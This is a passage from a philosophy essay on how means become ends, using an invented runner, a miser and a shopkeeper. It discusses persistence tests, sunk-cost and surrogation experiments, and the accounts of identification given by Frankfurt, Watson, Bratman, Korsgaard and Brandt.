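Rejoining is therefore the better choice, even though she will probably slide back. But this depends on how much harm the training does. If full training lowered her chance of good health from 0.60 to 0.35 instead of 0.50, it would be worth 6, and rejoining would be worth 0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.2. The suppers would then be slightly better again, so a final goal can be outweighed even though it counts in the calculation.

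### How to tell which case it is

To find out whether Ana loves running for itself, we can ask whether she would keep running if she could be just as healthy without it, and whether she would if she stopped caring about her health. This is called the persistence test. Schmidtz applies the idea to Kate, who becomes a surgeon. If Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige, and then stops wanting prestige, she no longer has any grounds for being a surgeon.

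The test is necessary because instrumental and final values often occur together in ordinary life. Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, points out that people can mistake one for the other when they reliably coincide. To find out whether you value biodiversity for itself, for example, you can imagine a rare species of rodent whose extinction would affect nothing else. If you wouldn't regard its extinction as a loss, you probably value biodiversity for what it supports.

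Ana could imagine a pill that gives her all the health benefits of running. She could also imagine that her friends would still meet her for supper and nobody would think less of her for giving up the marathon. If she would then never run again, running is a means for her, even if she says she loves it. If she would still go for a run, she wants at least some running for itself. She might run twice a week instead of five times, in which case most of her current training is still a means.

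Her answers to the two questions can differ. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan describes someone who treasures a scarf because a friend gave it to him, though he rarely wears it and has warmer ones. The scarf isn't a means to the friendship, and he wouldn't swap it for something that helped the friendship more. But he values it only as a token of the friendship, so it would presumably stop mattering to him if the friendship did.

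Ana might value running as an expression of care for her body. She would then refuse to replace it with a pill, but would lose interest in it if she stopped caring about her body. In this case the scans do undermine her reason to train, even though training isn't merely a means to health, because training that cracks her shin and thins her bones is a poor way to express that care.

Imagined cases are limited evidence because Ana may not know what she would do. She also has a motive to say that she loves running, since this would give her a reason to continue. It would help to know what she said about running before she saw the scans, and even more to know how she feels after six weeks of rest. If she misses only her friends' company, or being fit enough to climb the stairs, she can look for these elsewhere. If she is merely restless on Tuesday evenings, that may be habit. But if she envies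 people she sees running in the rain, she probably does love running.

### The miser and the shopkeeper

Nothing so far suggests that it is a mistake for a means to become an end, but some such changes look like mistakes. Tom grew up hungry and began saving money so that he would never be hungry again. At seventy he has far more than he could spend, yet he lives on tinned soup in an unheated flat and reads his bank statements in the evenings. Ruth, a shopkeeper, began giving honest change because customers don't return to a shop that cheats them. Now she runs down the street after a tourist who has overpaid and will never be back.

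Tom and Ruth both pass the persistence test. Tom would keep saving even if the state guaranteed him food for life, and Ruth would keep giving honest change even if no customer could ever find out. Both acquired their final ends through years of pursuing them as means, and both now act in ways that don't serve their original aims. Yet most people admire Ruth and feel sorry for Tom.

Tom may be coherent, since his plans fit together if he admits that he wants money for its own sake. They would conflict if he said he was saving for a comfortable old age, because he is already old and cold and could turn on the heating. But we would still feel sorry for him if he had given up on comfort, so something other than incoherence must explain the difference between him and Ruth.

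### Whether other people benefit

Mill says the difference is in the effects on other people. The love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to those around him, whereas nothing makes a person as much of a blessing to others as the love of virtue. He therefore approves of the love of money only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, but wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible. He also thinks it best that people love virtue even when it does no good. This applies to Ruth and the tourist, because a shopkeeper who stopped to consider whether each act of honesty was useful would be less reliable.

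This explains a lot, particularly about misers who starve their families or cheat their tenants. But suppose Tom lives alone, harms nobody and has left everything to a children's hospital, which would have received much less if he had spent his money on himself. His love of money may then serve the general happiness better than ordinary spending would, and Mill would have to approve of it on that ground. Mill could reply that Tom himself would be happier with other interests, which is probably true. The fault would then lie in what the love of money has done to Tom's own life, and we would need to know more about why that is bad for him when he says he is content.

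### Whether money is worth wanting for itself

The fact that money has no value in itself doesn't show that Tom is confused to want it for itself, because final value is not the same as intrinsic value. Korsgaard contrasts final goods with instrumental ones, and intrinsic goods with extrinsic ones, which get their value from elsewhere. If we conflate the two contrasts, we will wrongly conclude that anything with extrinsic value must be a mere means.

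That conclusion is too broad. It would mean that the man with the scarf was confused, since the scarf gets its value from a friendship. Korsgaard holds, with Kant and against G. E. Moore, that a thing can be good as an end because of the interest people take in it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) consider her argument misdirected because it relies on the idea that value has a "source", but they defend the view that some final values are not intrinsic. If this is right, Tom could in principle value money for its own sake without being confused.

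It doesn't follow that he is right to. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard contrasts her view with the subjectivist view that something can be good simply because somebody wants it. She thinks rational choice can make a thing good, so we still have to ask whether Tom's choice is rational. We might say that money is worth having only if someone will use it, and that Tom's hoard fails this condition while he lives. But the hospital will use it eventually, and the scarf's owner hardly uses the scarf. Korsgaard's distinctions rule out a bad argument against the miser, but they don't explain what is wrong with him.

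### Why people need ends of their own

Another approach is to ask what good it does us to have final ends. Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, begins from the familiar view that a means gets all its value from the end it serves. But having final ends can itself be useful. According to Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, Frankfurt thinks that final ends give our activities direction, make what we do seem important and keep us mentally alive, and that without any we would be indifferent and bored.

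This helps to explain why people turn means into ends so readily, but it counts partly in the miser's favour, because Tom's savings give him a purpose every morning and checking them never bores him. Frankfurt adds that the activity matters as well as the result. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, he imagines someone who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one with a smaller goal that required complex and varied activity. So Tom's life may have less meaning if he only counts his money than if he hunts for bargains and runs a small business, but this doesn't show why being a miser is a mistake.

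Schmidtz argues that people can adopt final ends for a purpose. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but doesn't know what she wants to do. She later settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieved it by coming to have another end.

Schmidtz argues that surgery can be an end for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. Her goal as a teenager was to settle on a career, and she achieved it when she settled on surgery. She may still value having a career, but she no longer has to look for one. Schmidtz compares this to his parked car, which is valuable to him all along but which he has to chase only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

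Ana's case is less deliberate than Kate's, since she took up running for her health and not in order to have something to love. On Schmidtz's account, even if someone simply finds herself gripped by an end, we can still ask whether acquiring it served another end she had at the time, such as finding something to live for. So Ana's love of running can be rational in this sense even though it came later and she didn't plan it.

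He also argues that such justifications needn't stop at an end that we just have to accept. We begin with an instinct to survive. Finding things to live for helps us survive, and we then have a reason to survive, because we need to be alive to pursue them. He accepts that this is circular but thinks the circle is harmless, since each link is a claim about how people work and could turn out to be false.

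Tom's life can form the same circle. He lives to save, saving keeps him going, and he needs to stay alive to save more. So we can't use the circle to tell a good set of ends from a bad one, and we have to compare Tom's ends with others he might have had.

### How much the miser has to live for

Schmidtz makes this comparison by asking how much an end gives a person to live for. He describes a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with his life, partly because he has lost the ability to find anything except chess important. We can criticise his choices even though he doesn't regret them, because he may have less to live for than he could have had, and will have nothing to live for if he ever tires of chess.

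This applies to Tom. His satisfaction is a weak defence if he is satisfied only because he no longer cares about food, warmth or company. Schmidtz also thinks people get much of their sense of importance from others who depend on them, and nobody depends on Tom. In Schmidtz's example, Bob wants to be high on drugs for its own sake, and the drugs make him less able to pursue other goals and less able to care about them. Saving has had a similar effect on Tom, though more slowly.

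By this standard, Tom fails to respond to reasons he has, such as the pleasure and company still open to him, but his history doesn't make this failure inevitable. Another man could love money for its own sake, collect it as others collect stamps, and still have a good dinner with his grandchildren on Sundays. That man's love of money would be odd, but it wouldn't be a fault.

The same standard can count against virtue. If Ruth started lying awake over every transaction and closed the shop early each day to recount the till, her honesty would leave her with less to live for. Mill could object too, since closing early would inconvenience her customers.

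There are two reasons to be cautious. First, some people thrive on a single interest. Schmidtz mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no home, job or family, lived out of a suitcase, and published about 1,500 papers before he died at eighty-three. Second, a cruel end could give someone a great deal to live for. A man who spends his life building an empire may be busy, skilled and surrounded by people who depend on him. Schmidtz's comparison doesn't show what is wrong with him, but Mill can point to the people the man has conquered. It seems best to use both standards, since a means that has become an end, such as a miser's money, can harm other people or crowd out the rest of the agent's life.

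Ana's love of running did neither for most of the last four years. It gave her friends, a skill she could keep improving and something to look forward to. It would start to resemble Tom's love of money if she were willing to lose the use of her leg for one more race, because she would then give up walks with her children and probably running itself.

If Ana does have to stop running, she won't be able to drop it as easily as someone puts the car keys back after learning that the supermarket has burned down. Schmidtz imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. Kate once thought there were plenty of other people she could marry, but she can't now go back to thinking that way and choose another. Her years with him have shaped that part of her life around him, and it may be a long time before anyone else could fill it. Ana's loss would be much smaller, but telling her to swim instead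 because it is equally good exercise would be like telling Kate to marry someone else.

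## What people do when a means works against its purpose

Ana's attachment to running would make it hard for her to stop, even if she decided she should. Psychologists and economists have studied how people behave in similar conflicts, usually over smaller things, such as a theatre ticket or a tub of ice cream. The experimenters pointed out the conflict to participants in only a few of these experiments, and those results bear most directly on what people do once they know about it.

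### Theatre tickets and sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that you can't recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe two friends with tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the friend who won his ticket decides to stay at home because the cold would outweigh the enjoyment. The other bought his ticket to enjoy himself, but he still wants to go, even though he would be miserable, so as not to waste the $12.

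Arkes and Blumer tested this on the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater, who paid $15, $13 or $8, assigned at random. The researchers left out six people who were buying as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid $15 used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

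This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people. Arkes and Blumer had predicted which group would go more often, so they used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. On two-sided tests, even the early differences would not have been significant at the usual level. Saving $7 also had no more effect than saving $2, which is odd. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) add in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that customers may have taken a higher price as a sign of better plays.

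The effects were much larger when Arkes and Blumer asked students about imaginary cases. In one, an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90 per cent complete. A rival then starts selling a faster, cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest of the money to finish the plane. Of 60 students told that the airline had spent nothing yet, only 10 would have spent its last $1 million to build the plane.

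Other students put the plane's chance of financial success at an average of 41 out of 100 if the airline had already invested and 34 if it had not. So past spending may affect what people believe as well as what they choose. If Ana's four years of training make her more optimistic about her shin, she could carry on without seeing any conflict.

Another imaginary case is harder to interpret. Students were asked to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, then noticed that both were on the same weekend. They were told they would enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 chose Michigan. When the story said a radio station had given the trips away, 44 of 86 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this comparison as a test of whether it matters whose money is at stake, and drew no firm conclusion. But the result also suggests that many students chose Michigan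 because a $100 trip sounds better, even though the story said they would enjoy it less.

Teaching people about sunk costs made no difference. Among 61 economics students who had covered the idea that semester in lectures and in their textbook, 33 per cent chose Michigan, compared with 32 per cent of psychology students who had taken economics and 36 per cent of those who had not. However, nobody showed the economics students that their own answer was an example of what they had learned. Similarly, Ana could know that too much running harms people and still be surprised by her own scans.

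### Smaller effects in later experiments

Ketel, Linde and colleagues (2014), in *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device*, ran a similar experiment with students who had signed up for extra tutorials at four Dutch universities. Each student drew a sealed envelope that set their price: the full €60 to €75, €10 less than that, only €10, or nothing. Because students could see that the discount was random, they had no reason to think it reflected the quality of the teaching. The published version, *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects* (2016), found no effect of price on attendance or exam performance in the full sample.

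They did find signs of an effect among the 45 per cent of students whom they classed as prone to it. They identified these students by asking at what prices they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked. But this group included anyone who would finish the bottle however little it cost, and some of these students may simply have disliked waste.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues had 1,806 people buy a ticket to an online task in which they counted zeros in a sequence. Before buying, everyone knew that the ticket might cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. People who paid $2.50 spent about 1.1 minutes longer on the task than people who paid $0.50. The average was 13.8 minutes. The researchers also varied how long people had to wait before they could skip an advertisement on YouTube, across 11,328 videos. People who had to wait longer did not watch more overall, partly because more of them left before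 the video started.

Some laboratory results are stronger. In *Evaluating the sunk cost effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. About 23 per cent kept the lottery they had earned. The researchers attribute roughly a third of this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it. Bogdanov (2026) found that people were more likely to continue a demanding task if they had already put more effort into it. But *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), which tested well-known stories on 395 people, casts doubt on how well such stories measure a person's tendency to commit the sunk cost fallacy.

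Past investment probably makes some people carry on, but the effect looks small when they are using something they have actually paid for. So we shouldn't assume that Ana is still running mainly because of the years she has put in.

Even when past spending does affect people, they may not be making a simple error about means. Arkes and Blumer think people want to avoid appearing wasteful. They asked students to imagine having two identical dinners, one costing $3 and the other $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and two chose the $3 one. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Arkes's later studies of wastefulness and replicated two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

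If the man with the football ticket thinks that going will save his $12, he is wrong, because the money is gone either way. But if he can't bear to look wasteful, going does serve one of his goals. We might think this goal is silly, but then we are criticizing what he wants rather than how he pursues it.

### Working for points

People can also lose track of a purpose before they have invested anything. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee, Yu and colleagues (2003) offered students a gallon of vanilla ice cream for six minutes' work or a gallon of pistachio for seven. About three quarters chose the shorter task and vanilla. Other students had the same choice, but earned points that they could exchange for the ice cream. The shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one earned 100. Vanilla required 50 to 99 points, and pistachio required 100. More than half of these students chose the longer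 task and pistachio.

The work and the ice cream were the same in both versions, so introducing points changed the choices of roughly a quarter of the students or more. Hsee and colleagues say that points created an "illusion of advantage". A hundred points sounds much better than 60, but a student who prefers vanilla gains nothing from the extra 40. They also found that points can make an uncertain reward seem certain, or make the return on extra effort seem steady when it is falling.

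Perhaps some students assumed that the ice cream worth 100 points must be better, much as theatregoers may have judged the plays by the price. But probably few of them wanted points for their own sake. If the experimenters had run out of ice cream, few students would have kept working, so the points would have failed the persistence test. The students therefore differ from Tom, who loves his savings. They seem to have overlooked what the points were for, and a reminder might well have corrected them.

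### Managers and their measures

Accounting researchers use the term "surrogation" for a similar mistake, in which a manager treats a performance measure as if it were the strategy it stands for. Suppose a hotel chain wants guests to come back, and uses a satisfaction score to track each hotel's performance. A manager who surrogates might pester guests for high ratings so much that they don't come back.

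In two experiments, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012, *Lost in translation*) found that managers surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim. If the hotel manager's bonus also depended on how many guests returned, she would lose money by pestering them. Having two measures might also remind her that neither is the aim itself.

A manager who chases a score for a bonus may know that she is driving guests away and care more about the money, like the official who follows the rules to keep his job. But *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that managers surrogated even when their pay didn't depend on the measure. Its results also support the idea that surrogating takes less effort than keeping the real aim in mind. Surrogation may therefore be a side effect of how derived goals save us thought.

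*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) reports a further experiment, in which managers surrogated less if they had helped choose the strategy. This fits Yudkowsky's impression that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves.

### Arguments against one's own choices

None of these results show what people do when someone explains the conflict to them. For that, the best-known experiments concern principles of choice. One of these principles comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and the economist Maurice Allais devised a problem that leads many people to break it. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. You have to choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

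| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, which guarantees a million dollars. They also choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of five million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of one million. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under Savage's principle you should ignore them, so anyone who chooses A should also choose C.

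Savage first chose A and D. After setting out the tickets in this way, he decided that he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They asked students to make the choices, had those who had broken Savage's principle read a defence of it and those who had followed it read a defence of Allais's position, and then let them all choose again. Few changed their minds, and most of those who had broken the principle continued to do so.

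These students were not necessarily stubborn or confused. A student who chose B and drew ticket 1 might always regret giving up a certain million. If she chose D and drew ticket 1, she could tell herself that she would probably have won nothing anyway. The table shows only the money, so a student who cares about this regret has a reason to reject Savage's claim that the two choices are alike.

### Principles that people had accepted

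Slovic and Tversky's students had not said beforehand that they accepted Savage's principle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which principles they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, the principle that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. Participants had a financial reason to answer sincerely, because their pay could depend on a choice the experimenters made for them using a principle they had selected.

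The participants then chose between lotteries. If a participant's choices broke a principle she had selected, the experimenters showed her the conflict. She could change her choices, withdraw the principle, or leave both as they were.

Most people wanted to follow the principles, but many then broke them. When they saw this, many revised their choices, which was more common than withdrawing the principle. Others left the conflict unresolved. The experimenters also offered rules that contradicted the standard principles, and far fewer people selected those, so participants were probably not just agreeing with whatever they read.

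A wide-scope rule would have allowed participants to resolve the conflict by changing either the principle or their choices, so a desire for coherence alone doesn't explain why they mostly kept the principle. They seem to have trusted it more than their individual choices and regarded those choices as mistakes. Some may instead have changed their answers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Whether endorsing a principle gave it any authority over their choices is a separate question.

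These experiments show that people sometimes correct themselves when they see that they have broken a standard they accept, and are less likely to do so when the standard is someone else's. They bear on Ana's case only indirectly. Ana trains for the sake of her health, but nobody chooses one lottery over another for the sake of transitivity. People can also check whether their choices are transitive just by looking at them, while Ana needs medical evidence to know that training is harming her, so she can dispute the conflict much more easily.

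### Keeping a judgement without a reason

In another kind of study, an interviewer tries to rebut every reason a person gives. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (*Moral Dumbfounding*, 2000) told students a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. If a student mentioned the risk of a deformed child, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. If a student said the pair would suffer emotionally, the interviewer pointed out that Julie and Mark hadn't.

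Many students kept their judgement anyway, and some admitted that they couldn't explain it. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that people often judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If so, answering someone's stated reasons may have little effect, because she never relied on them. The same could be true of Ana if she says she runs for her health but runs mostly from habit.

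Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that many participants don't believe siblings could do this without any risk of harm, whatever the experimenter says. Some also have reasons unrelated to harm, such as a belief that the act violates what a brother and sister owe each other. When Royzman and his colleagues excluded people with any of these reasons, they found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded.

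This is a convincing objection to treating every unmoved participant as someone without reasons. An experimenter can stipulate that nobody in a story is harmed, but that gives her listeners no evidence that such an affair would be harmless in real life. They can reasonably keep relying on what they know about families. Ana would have a similar excuse if her doctor had only asked her to suppose that running was bad for her, but he showed her scans.

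### What revising and persisting can show

When someone changes course after learning that a derived goal conflicts with her primary goal, the most likely explanation is often that she held the derived goal as a means and hadn't noticed that it was failing. If she carries on, she may be biased by habit or by what she has already invested, she may not believe what she has heard, or she may value the derived goal for itself.

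An invented example shows why persistence is harder to interpret. Suppose doctors show 100 runners scans like Ana's:

| Runners | Stop | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the doctor and run only for their health | 40 | 10 |
| Don't believe the doctor | 2 | 18 |
| Believe the doctor and love running for itself | 6 | 24 |

Of the 48 who stop, 40 (83 per cent) believed the doctor and ran only for their health. Of the 52 who carry on, 24 love running, 18 don't believe the doctor, and 10 continue out of habit or because of the years they have put into it. If all we know about a runner is that she carried on, each of these explanations is less than 50 per cent likely.

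We could ask the runners whether they believe the scans, much as Royzman and his colleagues asked about harm. The persistence test could pick out those who love running. To measure the effect of past investment, we could compare people who have trained for four years with people who have just signed up for a race, as Arkes and Blumer compared a half-built plane with one not yet started.

Stopping can be misleading too, because some people will do whatever a doctor tells them. Researchers could test for this in a harmless setting by falsely telling some participants that their choices conflict. If people revised their choices as often after a false report as after a true one, that would be evidence that they were deferring to the researchers rather than correcting a mistake.

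Even if we knew why each runner stopped or carried on, we would still have to ask whether she was right. The 24 who carry on because they love running may be giving it too much weight, and the six who love it but stop may have been able to run less and stay safe. Similarly, Slovic and Tversky found that Savage's argument persuaded few students, but Savage could still be right about which tickets should matter.

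## What the agent's endorsement adds

In the invented example, 24 of the 100 runners believed the doctor, loved running and kept running. They could differ in how they regard that love. One might hate it because it makes her run on a leg she wants to heal. Another might have thought about her bones for a month and decided to stand by her running anyway. Only the second runner endorses her love of running. Some philosophers think that whether a runner has any reason to run depends on this endorsement.

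### Three addicts

Frankfurt (1971) gives the best-known account of the difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as run. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug so that he can understand them, without wanting to take it. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition.

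Frankfurt imagines three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates his craving, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has sided with the wish to abstain, so he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, but only the third does so of his own free will.

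Ana could resemble any of them. She might run while wishing she could stay home, run without asking whether she wants to be someone who runs on a fracture, or run and be glad that she still loves running.

Frankfurt (2005) argues in his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, that a desire does not in itself give anyone a reason to act. The person who has it must decide whether to identify with it or reject it. Suppose a father who adores his son has a sudden desire to kill him, and is horrified. On Frankfurt's view, he has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. If he identified with the desire, he would give it some place in his order of preferences, however low.

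On this account, what Ana should do can depend on whether she identifies with her love of running, even if it feels just as strong either way. On the earlier figures, a love of running worth 20 made rejoining her group worth 23.2, while the Thursday suppers were worth 12. If she rejects that love in the way the father rejects his desire, it should count for nothing. Rejoining is then worth only 4.4, and the suppers are the better choice.

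### Whether a higher-order desire is just another desire

Watson objects in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. Suppose Ana wants to run, wants to rest, and wants the desire to rest to be the one she acts on. It isn't clear why this second-order desire should settle the matter. She may not care whether it is satisfied, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question, and so on without end.

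Frankfurt foresaw this regress. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question arises. Watson calls this arbitrary, and he seems right. Ana can decide that she has settled whether she really wants to be a runner, but the question would still be worth asking.

Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires to act on. To value something is to think it good, and a person's values are the ends and principles that she would say make up a good life, if she were calm and honest with herself. Someone can want a thing without valuing it at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values represent her own position because they form the standpoint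 from which she judges everything else. She can reject one of them from the standpoint of the others, but if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left.

Watson also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One thinks his desires are the work of the devil, while the other thinks sex is worthwhile but that celibacy would suit him better. Only the second man regards himself as giving something up. Similarly, if Ana values running and stops, she loses something by her own standards. If she sees her love of running as a compulsion, she loses nothing she values, though the craving may still bother her. Watson allows that an unwanted desire can give someone a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower, and a swim might rid Ana of her craving.

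In his later lectures, Frankfurt points out that we can judge something valuable and still have no interest in it, which counts against this account. Ana may not care about the cello at all, yet think that playing it well is a finer achievement than finishing a marathon. Watson could reply that his theory concerns what she thinks she should do in her own circumstances, and she doesn't think she should take up the cello. This reply helps, but it makes her judgement depend partly on what she already cares about, which is close to Frankfurt's view.

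### Decisions, satisfaction and policies

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) describes two later attempts by Frankfurt to stop the regress. In the first, he compares identifying with a desire to checking a sum. You could go on checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop when your answers agree and you have no reason to expect a different one. In the second, he says that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to change her condition. She needs no further desire for this, so the regress can't begin. Bratman has objected that depression or exhaustion could make someone satisfied in this sense. Ana, for example, has hardly endorsed her training if she has stopped questioning it only because she is too tired to think about it.

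David Velleman thinks identification can also be a way of hiding from oneself. His example is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. The Rat Man acknowledged only the love and tried to cut himself off from the hatred, and on Velleman's reading this made him ill. As Peeters reports, Frankfurt replied that repression makes a person unaware of a desire, whereas someone can reject a desire while knowing that she has it. The reply is fair if Ana admits that she is frightened for her health and decides to run anyway. It wouldn't help a runner who insisted that the frightened part of her wasn't really her, so that she didn't have to think about it.

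Bratman's own answer relies on policies. Ana's long-standing policy of completing every session in her plan is a policy about what to do. She can also have policies about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. For example, she might count the pleasure of running as a reason to go out, but give no weight to her wish to beat a woman from a rival club. A review of Bratman's *Structures of Agency* calls policies about reasons "self-governing policies".

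To explain why such policies speak for the agent, Bratman starts from the idea in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) that people see themselves as lasting through time and carrying out long projects. On a view that goes back to John Locke, the psychological connections between someone's past and present help make her one person. Plans and policies provide many of these connections. Ana's policies connect the woman who entered the race in the spring with the one who will run it in the autumn, so when they control her desires, it makes sense to say that she is controlling those desires. The policies' authority comes from the way they connect her life over time, so they don't need a further desire to support them. Some intentions lack this authority, since people sometimes form intentions against their own judgement and feel alienated from what they then do.

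Bratman's account is a better answer to the regress than calling a commitment decisive. It also fits Ana, who wants different things at six in the morning and at noon but may have one policy throughout. But Tom the miser also has a policy of treating the cost of anything as a nearly conclusive reason against it, and for fifty years this has organised his life more thoroughly than most people's policies organise theirs. Bratman's account explains why saving is Tom's own goal, but gives no reason to think he should keep saving.

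### Who Ana takes herself to be

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that when we notice a desire, we can step back and ask whether to act on it. However strong the desire is, we need a reason to act on it, and for Korsgaard a reason is a consideration that survives this reflection. We reflect from what she calls a practical identity, a description under which we value ourselves, such as being a mother, a nurse or a runner.

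As a runner, Ana may endorse her wish to race. But she is also a mother who wants to go on walks with her children, and as a mother she may be unable to endorse running on a fracture. To settle what she has reason to do, she has to work out how these identities fit together. She could give one up, or decide that a good runner rests when injured.

Korsgaard accepts that people can give up identities like these. She thinks the regress ends with our identity as humans, which we can't give up while we act for reasons. By "human" she means a reflective creature that needs reasons to act. She argues that anyone who values anything must therefore value humanity, in herself and in others.

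Wallace and Kiesewetter classify this as Kantian constructivism, the view that the principles of practical reason bind us because we can't act as rational agents without committing ourselves to them. Realists think instead that there are facts about what we have reason to do before we deliberate. If they are right, careful reflection can help Ana discover her reasons, but she can still get them wrong, just as she could misread a scan.

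The philosopher G. A. Cohen tested Korsgaard's view with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. If this identity survives his reflection, he seems to have an obligation to do terrible things. Korsgaard answers that he would give it up if he reflected far enough, because it conflicts with the value of humanity, though she accepts that in a sense he has the obligation until then. Her view therefore depends heavily on the argument about humanity. If that argument fails, people could give themselves a reason to do almost anything by identifying with it. If it succeeds, it limits what Ana can have reason to do to other people, but it is hard to see how she could use it to decide whether a marathon is worth the loss of some bone.

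### Facing the facts again and again

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed to test desires by exposing them to information. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt counts a desire as irrational when it would fade if the person kept judging the established facts clearly. In the procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at moments when they could affect the desire, and nobody tells her what to want.

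Ana could look at her scans before each run and remember how the second fracture felt. She should also picture her friends waiting at the corner and the last mile of a good run, which are relevant too. If she lost interest in running, her desire would have been irrational, even if she had endorsed it until then. The test seems to suit Tom as well. He grew up hungry, and Brandt thought that early deprivation could leave people with exaggerated desires. If Tom's urge to save weakened each time he vividly imagined how many years of food his money would buy, we could criticise that urge without mentioning its effects on other people.

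We can see one difficulty from some invented figures. Suppose Ana's wish to run has a strength of 10. She has 4 of this because she enjoys running and 6 because she spent years associating it with health. Each time she studies the scans, she loses a fifth of whatever remains of the second part. After ten viewings, the strength of her wish is:

$$4 + 6 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 4.6$$

Another runner has the same history and sees the same scans, but loses only 1 per cent each time. After ten viewings, the strength of her wish is:

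$$4 + 6 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 9.4$$

Both women acquired most of their desire through the same mistake, but the second woman's desire does far better on the test because it is harder to shift. After 300 viewings it would have fallen to about 4.3, so whether it counts as rational depends on how many viewings we require. If her association with health never weakened, the desire would count as rational however many viewings she went through.

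Velleman raised a different problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). We can represent the same facts in many ways, and each can affect us differently. Ana might see an X-ray, a graph of fracture rates or a film of an old woman who can't climb her stairs. All three could be accurate and vivid, but she might give up running after the film and carry on after the graph. To choose the format that leads her to want the right thing, we would need to know what the right thing was before we used the test.

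In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard questions whether vivid awareness always improves a desire. An honest official might start taking bribes if he kept dwelling on everything the money could buy. Someone might stop enjoying dinner parties if he constantly pictured what was going on inside the other guests' bodies. The official's wish to stay honest and the guest's wish for company would fail a test of vivid awareness, but neither seems irrational. Ana could likewise think about her bones until she was afraid to walk downstairs.

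Peter Railton's version avoids part of this problem. In the passage Murphy quotes, Railton asks what a person would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. After seeing so many scans, the informed Ana might be sick of running but still want the actual Ana to enjoy three short sessions a week. Her own distaste therefore doesn't settle the matter. But Railton also requires vivid information, so Velleman can still ask how we should present that information to her.

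### The four combinations

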